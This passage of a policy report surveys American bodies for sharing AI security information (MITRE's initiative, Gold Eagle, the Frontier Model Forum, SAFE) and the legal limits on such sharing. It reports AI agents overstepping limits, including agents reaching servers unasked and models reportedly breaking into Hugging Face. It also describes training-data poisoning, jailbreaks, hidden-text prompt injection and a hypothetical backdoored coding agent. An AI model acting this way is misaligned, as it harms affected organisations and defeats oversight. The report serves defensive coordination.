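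AVID also covers much more than security, with three main headings: security, ethics and performance. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country's name. The developer should know about this, but a bank's security team would have nothing to block. The headings can also mislead, because AVID puts privacy under performance but the theft of training data through a model's answers under security. A centre that imported AVID's records would need to filter them, and selecting only those under "security" would miss some relevant ones.

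The AI Incident Database is far larger, with 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them in March 2026. It includes near misses, which Bieringer and colleagues leave out of their definition of an incident. Nearly every entry has a title, a description and a date, and lists the system involved, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed or nearly harmed. Many of the best-known entries, such as one about a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, involve no attacker.

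The fields that would separate attacks from accidents are optional. Contributors can classify an incident by the attacker's intent, the type of failure or the stage of the system's life cycle, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries have only the basic fields. A search for poisoning that returns three cases may therefore miss many others that nobody classified. In one of the optional schemes, the person who labels an incident's technical cause can add a confidence level and quote the passage that supports the label. This feature is worth copying because it lets later analysts check the label.

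Incomplete records make statistics on AI attacks hard to trust. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a finding that 53.6 per cent of 500 attacks targeted models, 35.2 per cent data and 11.2 per cent deployment. They credit it to a 2025 paper by Olutimehin and colleagues, who used a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". But ATLAS had only 42 case studies in November 2025, some of which describe security exercises rather than real attacks. An earlier study found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined. The 500 must therefore include something other than ATLAS's documented cases, and Krawczyk and colleagues don't explain what. Until someone shows that the entries record real attacks, a centre shouldn't use these percentages to decide how many analysts to assign to each category.

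MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative comes closest to what a sharing centre would need. It grew out of two years of exchanges among ATLAS users, and MITRE (2024) launched it with help from more than 15 companies, with FS-ISAC also among the partners. The initiative accepts reports of both attacks and accidents, removes identifying details and shares the reports with trusted contributors. Its format builds on STIX and covers the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident.

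A case study that Colter and colleagues published at the launch shows what can happen when a weakness has no agreed record. Ray is a program for running AI work across many computers. One of its features let outsiders submit tasks without authorisation, but its developers disputed whether this was a vulnerability, so security scans didn't include it. Attackers used the feature for seven months to steal sensitive information and computing power. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

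It is hard to tell how much members use the initiative. In their May 2026 account of the wider project, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident, but they did not say how many incidents members had shared. Access may also limit the initiative's usefulness. According to SecurityWeek, organisations can submit an incident through the public website, and MITRE then considers them for membership. A hospital that has never had an AI incident would have nothing to submit, so it might not receive the reports that could help it avoid one.

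## What existing and proposed centres cover

A hospital that can't join MITRE's initiative can look to several other American bodies that now share information about AI security or plan to. These bodies cover different threats. The table compares them with the industry ISACs and the proposed official AI-ISAC.

| Body | Who runs it | Who takes part | Threats covered | What members exchange | Status |
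|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ISACs | Their members | Firms and public bodies in one industry | AI-enabled attacks, along with all others; some advice on flaws in models and poisoning | Alerts, indicators, advice | Running |
| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | Organisations that MITRE admits after they submit an incident | Attacks on AI systems, and accidents | Anonymised incident reports | Running since 2024 |
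| Frontier Model Forum | The AI industry | Six large AI companies | Flaws in models, poisoning, theft and extraction of models, dangerous capabilities | Confidential findings about models and attackers | Sharing agreement since 2025 |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, with CISA and others | Federal agencies, infrastructure companies, open-source software groups | Flaws in ordinary software | Vulnerability reports, priorities, fixes | Running since July 2026 |
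| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 organisations, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Incidents and near misses involving AI, especially agents | Confidential reports, public guidance | Proposed August 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | The White House | Federal officials, who deal with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society | AI-powered attacks, among other subjects | Possibly reports of attacks | Announced October 2026 |
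| Official AI-ISAC | DHS | Not settled | Not defined | Threat information | Proposed July 2025 |

A private body at Kennedy Space Center in Florida already uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the centre that the government proposed. If DHS opens a centre under the same name, an engineer who looks it up during an attack could send confidential details to the wrong organisation.

### Gold Eagle and flaws in ordinary software

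President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse for software flaws, in which the government would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its tasks include coordinating the search for flaws, confirming that they are real and deciding which fixes come first, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The administration announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

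A bank whose AI scanner finds a bug in the program that opens invoice attachments could report it to Gold Eagle through a tool that CISA and the Treasury launched in August. The tool is meant to spot duplicate reports and help staff confirm the real ones (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Engineers from government and industry then rank the bug against others and work on a fix. In July, a senior official told The Record and other outlets that the administrators were still building a way to distribute the reports without leaks. Attackers could use a leaked list of unrepaired flaws.

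Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, helped build the platform that receives the reports. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, also described a hub called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. CERT/CC already uses a platform of that name to deal with suppliers, so Gold Eagle probably relies on some of the same systems that CERT/CC used to handle the two chatbot jailbreaks in 2025.

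The Gold Eagle clearinghouse has a much narrower scope than CERT/CC. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes its subject as the security of "software and networks", with AI used to find flaws. That would include a prompt injection that GitLab could stop by changing its own code, but not a poisoned dataset or a jailbreak, where there is no code to repair. Gold Eagle makes AI-enabled attacks harder by removing bugs before criminals find them, but it isn't designed to share information about the criminals.

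When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't said which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them. A month later, Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts thought the government had promised too much, though they expected the clearinghouse to give some help with deciding what to fix first.

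Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued in CPO Magazine that coordination "does not create the engineers" needed to install fixes. CISA lists more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to exploit and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them, but audits still find some open after the deadline. A hospital with two technicians would benefit from a short, prioritised list, but could still fall behind if AI also makes the list longer. Krell wanted the government to pay for repairs as well, including support for open-source maintainers.

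### The Frontier Model Forum's six companies

The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to covering the first two categories. In March 2025, its member firms signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and new abilities that could cause serious harm.

Six companies can keep secrets more easily than hundreds, but a warning shared only within the group would not have reached DeepSeek, X, or customers who had built products on the affected models. In 2025, the same jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's and X's chatbots and on those of Forum members.

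Critics disagree about what the Forum lacks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points to the government's absence and the lack of legal protection for sharing competitive secrets. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in participation, in the depth of the Forum's security work and in day-to-day sharing of operational information. Adding the government would do little to widen participation, because the missing parties include smaller developers and the businesses that use AI.

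### SAFE and the incidents nobody reports

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that sell or use AI, formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 August the Alliance proposed SAFE, a confidential channel for reporting AI incidents. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Alliance's members include large users of AI, such as Visa, BlackRock and Capital One.

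SAFE would accept reports of near misses. Suppose the accounting department's agent tries to open the payroll server without being asked, and the access rules stop it. The company has no breach to report, and no other company learns that the agent does this. Under the proposal, the company could report the attempt in confidence. The Alliance would analyse it, notify others who might be affected and look for the same failure among its members. It could then publish a test or a detection rule that other companies could run.

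In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Krell said that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary "never gets published". Krell also thought the usual process for software flaws is poorly suited to such cases.

The draft calls for reviews of everything around a model, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. It also calls for independent governance, so that no single supplier can control the findings. Independence matters because the companies that led the drafting sell AI chips, software and security products, and some findings could embarrass them or a competitor.

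When SAFE appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the Alliance. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had caused the best-known agent incidents of the summer. If an agent built on a model from any of the three companies misbehaves, Alliance analysts can examine the agent's tools and permissions, but they may need the model's developer to help them find out why the model acted as it did. The Alliance could notify the developer as an affected organisation, but it would have no assurance that the developer would report its own incidents in return.

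The proposal's scope is also a little unclear. Muncaster noticed that Nvidia presented SAFE as a response to incidents with agents, while the Linux Foundation, which published the draft, referred to AI security incidents in general and didn't mention agents specifically. The broader scope would include flaws in models, poisoning and accidents, whereas one limited to agents would exclude incidents such as the poisoning of a company's spam filter.

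### The White House task force and CISA's absence

The Super Intelligence Force has a wider purpose than security. Trump wanted it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026). In November it was considering the reporting of AI-powered attacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Those reports would cover only the third category.

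In November the Justice Department formed its own AI group, which coordinates its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The group is also the department's main link to the White House task force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). This could help victims whose attackers are within reach of American courts. But a company whose agent had broken into someone else's server might hesitate to report it to a task force in regular contact with prosecutors.

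CISA would normally connect such a task force with infrastructure operators, but Geller found the agency missing from public discussion of the task force's work. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that more than a thousand people had left CISA, including important AI security experts. Nick Andersen, the CISA official who spoke about the AI-ISAC in February, insisted that the agency was ready to take a leading role. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, thought CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help policymakers understand the threat. Suzanne Spaulding, who once led the office that became CISA, argued that the agency should help write the government's plan instead of waiting for orders.

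CISA is only partly absent, since it helps run Gold Eagle. The federal government has split related work three ways. Software flaws go to the Treasury and CISA, reports of AI-powered attacks may go to the White House task force, and DHS is still responsible for setting up the AI-ISAC. If a criminal's AI found a bug in a water company's billing software and used it to steal passwords, the company might have reason to contact all three.

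### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Each of the older ISACs had an industry to serve, so they didn't have to argue about whom to admit. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector, which would give an AI ISAC a defined industry too. The sector would include model developers, data centres that run models, makers of specialised chips, and platforms that deliver AI to customers.

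If the president agreed to the designation, a lead agency would coordinate the sector's security. A 2022 law would require AI companies to report serious incidents, and intelligence agencies would assess the risks to the sector and share what they could with companies. The designation would define the likely members of a sharing centre but would not itself create one. The centre would mainly cover attacks on AI, including flaws in models, poisoning and theft. A hospital facing AI-written phishing emails would still turn to the health sector's bodies.

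The nonprofit relies on a four-part test that CISA developed. A sector should:

- provide a common function to the economy, government or society;
- cause severe harm if an attack or accident disrupted it;
- face risks that existing rules don't manage adequately;
- benefit from the coordination that the designation brings.

Space and biotechnology were candidates to become separate sectors in 2024, but the government turned both down. Officials said that space was already part of too many other sectors to make sense alone, and that the risks of biotechnology were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI differs because it faces poisoning, distillation and the theft of model weights, and because many products depend on a few models. This answers the objection about distinctive risks better than the one about overlap, although copying weights from a server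 is still an ordinary break-in. AI is at least as widespread as space technology, as the nonprofit's own examples from banking, energy and defence show.

Matt Hayden, a former DHS official who worked on infrastructure security, told Johnson that agencies would fight over which one should lead, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more involved in AI. The nonprofit favours CISA, which already manages eight sectors. Bob Kolasky, who led CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson that he expected AI developers to receive the designation eventually. But he warned against telling a new sector to work like the other 16, which differ greatly in how well they function.

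ANCHOR-CI, a programme DHS introduced in July, may be a quicker way to bring AI developers into the existing system than creating a new sector, which requires a presidential decision. It lets CISA's director call meetings about new threats at short notice and add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could add OpenAI to the information technology sector, for example, but that wouldn't settle who should handle reports of poisoned data.

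### A centre for the companies that build the largest models

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned that someone could secretly change a model before its customers receive it. An attacker might make the model worse, which they call sabotage, or make it serve the attacker's interests, which they call subversion. A subverted model might have a trigger, as the poisoned spam filter does. A future model might instead have a "secret loyalty", working for the attacker across many situations without a trigger, though they don't think current models are capable enough for this.

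Such an attack often has two stages. The attacker first breaks into the developer's systems or recruits an employee, then tampers with the training. Poisoning public data can make the first stage unnecessary. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want an AI-ISAC that handles ordinary attacks on AI companies as well as attacks peculiar to machine learning. Its members would be:

- five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI;
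- the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft;
- security agencies, including the NSA, FBI and CISA.

The agencies would provide profiles of attackers, intelligence about unpublished software flaws and alerts about ongoing operations. The companies would report incidents, new attack methods and early signs of a coordinated campaign. The shared information would cover flaws in models, attacks on training data and some AI-enabled attacks on AI companies. Other industries would deal with their own phishing and malware.

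Banerjee and Aarne think this design is necessary because they read the Action Plan as covering only infrastructure that uses AI, not the companies that develop it. The plan does emphasise infrastructure, but it doesn't list members, so DHS could invite developers without changing it.

Banerjee and Aarne's own scenario shows a weakness in the proposed centre's membership. In 2028, Chinese spies break into an AI company and learn how it filters training data. They fill public code collections with text that passes the filter, and the company trains a programming agent on it. The agent adds subtle bugs to software that it recognises as American. The company discovers this after nine months, when banks, defence contractors and government agencies have already installed the faulty software. The developer and its rivals would belong to the centre, but the banks and contractors would not, and Banerjee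 and Aarne don't explain how the warning would reach them.

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which let users get past the safeguards of its R1 model. A centre that included American intelligence agencies would be unlikely to admit DeepSeek. A smaller American developer that trained on the same repositories would also have needed a warning about the text, but it too would have been outside the centre.

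### One professional body for all AI security incidents

Gekker and colleagues prefer a broader organisation. They drew up their priorities through interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. They don't identify the sharing proposal as one that would bring those companies business, and RAND, the research organisation where some of the others work, had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

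This design would combine reporting, analysis, joint responses and contact with government in a single professional body, perhaps an ISAC. Developers, large users of AI and public agencies would take part. The threats listed include poisoning, distillation, break-ins by foreign states, dishonest employees and misuse of AI products, as well as near misses and failures peculiar to AI. It is the only one of the three designs that clearly covers all three categories.

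Analysts would first define the types of incident and compare them with existing procedures. For the poisoned email collection, for example, they would check whether a company could detect the poisoning, whether staff knew whom to tell, and whether anyone had written down how to repair the filter. Gekker and colleagues call this groundwork "a prerequisite for nearly all other efforts". They would extend ATT&CK and STIX where possible, so that members don't have to maintain a separate vocabulary.

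Elsewhere they warn against standardising terms too early, because useful differences between approaches could disappear. A centre could follow both pieces of advice by starting with a draft, testing it on real reports and revising it. Waiting for everyone to agree on the categories is the greater risk, because agents would meanwhile go on causing incidents that no category had anticipated.

A body this broad would also repeat existing work. Misuse of AI products includes writing phishing emails with chatbots, and the industry ISACs already handle phishing, as IT-ISAC argued in opposing the official proposal. Gekker and colleagues want written limits on what members share, partly to keep security work separate from commercial coordination, but they don't say where the limit on AI-enabled attacks should fall.

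Confidentiality may be a harder problem. A developer might describe a new jailbreak to five rivals that face the same threat, but not to several hundred customers, some of whom could leak it. Gekker and colleagues suggest levels of access, with the most sensitive details limited to those who need them. The single body would then contain several smaller groups, and the developers' group would look much like the Frontier Model Forum. The advantage would be that the same staff could turn a confidential report into a warning for everyone else.

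If no such body appears, other organisations could still build useful parts of it, including a shared collection of incidents, a standard reporting form and methods for removing sensitive details.

### A classified centre that starts with biology

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a third kind of centre. Hersman, who formerly directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, worries that AI could help people develop biological and other weapons. The relevant intelligence about foreign governments and terrorists is often highly classified, so AI companies design safeguards without knowing what real attackers are trying to do. The government, meanwhile, can't see what suspicious users ask the companies' models.

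An AI Threat Fusion Center would let both sides examine this information together. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of behaviour, dangerous prompts and answers, and evidence of new abilities, but not identifiable user records. Staff with security clearances would compare these reports with intelligence, test models in secret and warn companies about specific dangers. The centre would begin with biology and add other subjects later. Hersman leaves AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities to the ISACs, so the centre's work would mostly fall outside the three categories, though it would cover jailbreaks that unlock help with a weapon.

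Hersman starts with biology partly because cyberattacks are common and defenders already have ways to share information about them. Government and industry have no such arrangement for biological risks. Hersman cites a benchmark on which models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but acknowledges that it measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. Known cases of biological misuse are rare, so a new centre might at first receive few reports of confirmed incidents and spend most of its time on tests and suspicious requests.

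The law can also discourage companies from reporting. If a company discovers that its model gives weapons advice, passing on the details could break export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technical information. Hersman argues that a formal centre could set out who may receive such details and how, though Congress might have to change the law. Companies would also need a guarantee that regulators and police wouldn't use their reports against them, especially after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

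Secrecy would limit what the centre could do with its findings. Security clearances take a long time to get and are open only to US citizens, which excludes many people who work on advanced models. If intelligence revealed that a group was using a chatbot to look for a supplier of dangerous DNA, the people best placed to stop the order would be staff at DNA companies, few of whom would have a clearance. Hersman proposes writing less secret versions of the findings that more people can read. This could work if the warning says which orders to check, but a vague warning might not give the recipient anything to act on.

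Hersman would keep the centre American at first and connect it to foreign partners later, because negotiating a joint body would take too long. The proposed partners include Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models. In August the institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Muncaster. Such findings would be valuable to a sharing centre, but the institute is not a membership organisation where a hospital or bank could report its own incidents. CIRCL's public vulnerability database in Luxembourg doesn't replace confidential sharing either.

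### Where coverage overlaps and where it stops

Each of the three main categories has at least one existing body, but these bodies often serve only some of the organisations that a threat affects.

| Threat | Who handles it now or might soon | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary software, found with AI | Gold Eagle, the CVE Program, CERT/CC | Enough people to install fixes |
| Flaw in a model | The Frontier Model Forum, and CERT/CC in a few public cases | Regular warnings to customers |
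| Poisoned training data | The Frontier Model Forum, MITRE's initiative | A channel for smaller developers and the curators of public datasets |
| Model extraction | The Frontier Model Forum, government advisories | A regular exchange with developers outside the Forum |
| AI-enabled attack | Industry ISACs, and perhaps the White House task force | Early warnings from AI providers to intended victims |
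| Agent that breaks rules without an attacker | MITRE's initiative, and SAFE if it opens | A commitment from the largest developers to report |
| Help with biological or other weapons | The Frontier Model Forum, separate contacts between companies and government | A permanent classified channel, and a route to health authorities and DNA companies |

The clearest duplication is in ordinary software, where one bug could have a CVE number, a case at CERT/CC and an entry in Gold Eagle. This does little harm if all three records use the same number and the supplier has to answer only once. Otherwise, the supplier could spend time proving that three reports describe the same bug, which is the waste Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent.

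Banks could end up reporting the same AI-enabled attack to three bodies. They already report attacks to FS-ISAC, and the White House task force may ask for those involving AI. A broad AI-ISAC would be a third recipient. A bank would have to write most of these reports while still dealing with the attack, and each recipient might define AI involvement differently. Sending one report to FS-ISAC, which could pass it on, would save the bank that work.

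The accounting department example shows the gaps. If the department finds the invoice with hidden text, its industry ISAC can circulate the sender's address, and the department can tell the company that made the invoice reader. But none of the bodies in the table has the regular job of warning that company's other customers, who may work in hospitals, shops or local government. If the department discovers that its email collection is poisoned, it can submit the case to MITRE, but other people who downloaded the collection will hear about it only if they belong to the same initiative or the curator tells them.

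The competing designs would fill these gaps unevenly. Banerjee and Aarne's design would strengthen links between large developers, which already have the Forum, and add the government. Hersman's would cover classified information about weapons. The design from Gekker and colleagues would include large users of AI but might still leave out a small firm with one spam filter. The Action Plan's emphasis on infrastructure may be more useful than Banerjee and Aarne suggest, because hospitals and water companies have fewer sources of information about flaws in models than OpenAI or Google do. An AI-ISAC for such organisations would still depend on developers for most of its early warnings.

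## How category boundaries affect a centre's usefulness

Developers will send early warnings only if the legal risk seems acceptable. In the United States, that risk depends largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits when they share certain kinds of threat information. Congress wrote the act years before ChatGPT, so the threats it covers don't quite match the ones an AI centre might want to cover.

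### Four reports under the 2015 sharing act

The act protects "defensive measures", such as a filter rule that blocks an attack, and "cyber threat indicators". According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including "a method of defeating a security control", a security vulnerability, an attacker's remote control of a computer, the harm caused by an incident, and "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat".

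Three of these terms have their own definitions:

- **Security control:** a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system, or of its information, against unauthorised efforts to harm them.
- **Security vulnerability:** any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control.
- **Cybersecurity threat:** an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system or the information on it. An action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" doesn't count.

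None of the definitions mentions AI. The table applies them to four reports that a centre might receive. The first reading follows directly from the wording, but the other three are inferences that a court could reject.

| Report | Does the definition cover it? | What the answer depends on | Status of this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that a chatbot wrote | Yes | Nothing in the definition turns on who or what wrote the code | Settled by the text |
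| A poisoned dataset | Probably | Whether the tampering was "unauthorized" | Inference |
| A jailbreak | Sometimes | Whether the model's safeguard is a "security control" | Inference |
| Distillation through paid accounts | Doubtful, unless the distiller also used false names or stolen keys | The words "solely" and "consumer" | Inference, and the least certain |

The definition clearly covers a victim's sharing of the malware's fingerprint and the address of its server. It covers the AI provider's evidence less clearly, because the gang's requests to the chatbot would probably count only as "any other attribute" of the threat, and that part of the definition applies only if no other law prohibits the disclosure.

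The poisoned email collection fits fairly well, because the attacker set out to damage the integrity of spam filters. But some poisoning involves no break-in. Someone who buys an expired domain is allowed to change its content, and anyone is allowed to edit Wikipedia, so a lawyer could argue that neither act is unauthorised. The better argument seems to be that the attack is unauthorised because the attacker had no permission to alter the developer's model, the real target.

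The act defines a security control by the protection it gives to an information system, but a chatbot's refusal to write phishing emails protects the people who would receive them. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text may therefore fall outside the definition. The hidden text that made the accounting department's agent send out a password fits much more easily, because it defeated the controls on a server. A jailbreak that reliably produces working malware lies somewhere between these cases.

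Distillation is the hardest case. A paying customer who trains a rival model on a model's answers has broken a contract, and the act excludes breaches of consumer terms. However, a business contract for access to a model isn't clearly a consumer contract, and opening an account under a false name involves more than a breach of terms. The developer would also have to show that copying a model's abilities harms the confidentiality of its system. Most of these questions don't arise for reports about stolen keys and networks of fake accounts.

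The definitions can cover an AI agent acting without a human attacker, because they define an "incident" as an occurrence that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority", whether or not a person is responsible. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to qualify. A report that a chatbot helped someone with a dangerous pathogen probably wouldn't, because no information system was at risk.

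### What the protection includes

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* section bars lawsuits against a private company for sharing or receiving a qualifying report, if the company followed the act's rules. The act also exempts reports sent to the government from public records requests and preserves their trade secret protection. Under another part of the U.S. Code, regulators generally can't use these reports to take action against a company's lawful activities, though the reports may inform new cybersecurity rules.

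Prosecutors have more freedom, because the government may use the information it receives to investigate several types of crime, including computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. A developer that reported its own agent for breaking into another company would therefore be protected from some lawsuits over the report but could still be prosecuted over the break-in.

When a company sends an indicator to the federal government by email, web form or automatic link, its protection from lawsuits also depends on using the process run by DHS. Follow-up messages about an earlier report and contact between a company and its regulator are exempt from this requirement. On this reading, a bank that emailed the White House task force directly could lose the protection. The president can designate another agency to run a second process, but not the Defense Department, which includes the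 NSA. Banerjee and Aarne's proposed centre, which would include the NSA, would need a civilian agency to receive the companies' reports.

A company can benefit from the act without belonging to an ISAC, since the act covers exchanges between private companies generally. But federal law defines an "Information Sharing and Analysis Organization" by its work on critical infrastructure information, so a body that dealt only with flaws in consumer chatbots might not qualify. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which Johnson says some experts urge, would remove most of the doubt.

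### An act that keeps expiring

Congress originally set the act to end on 30 September 2025 (U.S. Code, *Construction and preemption*). Since then, the act has depended on short extensions, and Matishak (2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*) counts "a handful" of lapses in two years. The latest extension moved the end date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

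*The House passes a short-term government funding bill* (Freking, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 344 to 74 on 9 December for a spending bill that would fund most of the government until 19 March and extend the act again. At the time of the vote, the Senate was still working on its own larger package.

A longer renewal has wide support outside Congress. In November, three dozen business groups asked for ten more years, and *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported that they gave AI threats as a reason. They wanted lawmakers to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and insists that any long renewal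 include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

Information that companies shared before a lapse in legal protection stays protected, but a report first shared during the lapse doesn't. A centre could write confidentiality and liability terms into its membership contract to cover such periods. Those terms would settle disputes between members, but they wouldn't prevent lawsuits from outsiders, such as a customer whose prompts a developer had passed on.

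The WIMWIG Act, a House bill, would update the existing law's definitions to include new methods of attack and new "attack surfaces", such as AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Advances Chairman Garbarino, Rep. Ogles Bills to Preserve Critical Cybersecurity Tools* (2025). The bill would also renew the law until 2035, The Record reported. Amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would add one-time classified briefings, or "read-ins", for selected people at companies that own or operate AI. This would partly solve the problem that few AI staff have security clearances.

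Congress hasn't passed the WIMWIG Act. If it did, calling AI an attack surface would strengthen the case for protecting reports of prompt injection and poisoning, where the AI system is the target. It might not help protect reports of distillation or of jailbreaks that produce only text. A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST develop guidance on foreign distillation campaigns, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Guidance could help companies agree on what to look for, but it isn't legal protection against lawsuits.

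### Antitrust limits

Rival companies that exchange information risk being accused of collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure them in a joint policy statement in 2014. OODA Loop quotes the agencies as rejecting the idea that antitrust is "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The 2015 sharing act went further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or help each other deal with a cybersecurity threat.

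The exemption has limits that affect AI companies more than most. The act doesn't permit boycotts, or exchanges of "price or cost information, customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning". Unlike most attackers in ordinary threat sharing, a distiller is a customer of all the companies exchanging information. If three developers exchange lists of suspicious accounts, they are also exchanging parts of their customer lists, and some of those customers will be innocent. If they then agree to close a reseller's accounts, the agreement could look like a boycott. It would be safer for each developer to receive the warning and decide for itself whether to close the accounts.

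Reports of dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, because a developer that warns its rivals about what its next model can do with payroll software also reveals its product plans. The developer could reduce the resulting antitrust risk by sending the warning only to the software's supplier and the government, which aren't competitors, but then other developers wouldn't learn that their own next models might soon have the same ability.

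Lawmakers have considered antitrust exemptions written for AI, including one in the bill on distillation and other security risks that members of both parties introduced in July. Under a proposed amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026), companies would have no immunity if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission determined that they weren't acting in good faith or were unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. That might not reassure a company's lawyers much, because the determination could come after the company had shared information.

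### ANCHOR-CI and candid discussion

Companies also need to discuss things that aren't yet indicators, such as a suspicion or a near miss. For years they did this in meetings of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) body. DHS closed CIPAC in 2025 and replaced it 15 months later with ANCHOR-CI, short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure.

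ANCHOR-CI's charter omits the protections that members of the old council valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Under CIPAC, executives could discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

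The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 should still protect a file fingerprint shared at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, but the discussion around it is less protected. If a developer tells the meeting that its agents sometimes try to access servers they have no reason to use, and that it doesn't know why, other companies could learn a lot, but the report may not describe a specific threat or vulnerability. AI security still has few agreed indicators, so much of what members want to discuss is likely to be similarly unspecific. The lack of protection for these discussions may therefore matter more for model flaws than for phishing.

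The administration has noticed the reluctance to share, and on 7 December it told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to volunteer more information, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. The White House task force had earlier discussed reporting without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the discussion created no new protection. Even if regulators promise to be lenient, they can't prevent private lawsuits.

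### A worked example with 1,000 reports

Even with perfect legal protection, members would stop reading if most reports didn't concern them. This example uses invented numbers to show how a centre's remit affects the share of reports that are relevant to its members. Of 1,000 reports in a year, 200 are about flaws in models, 100 are about cases involving training data and 700 are about AI-enabled attacks. The first table shows how many of these each type of member could use.

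| Member | Flaws in models | Training data | AI-enabled attacks | Total useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 160 | 80 | 70 | 310 |
| Hospital that uses AI products | 60 | 10 | 210 | 280 |
| Water company that uses no AI | 0 | 0 | 210 | 210 |

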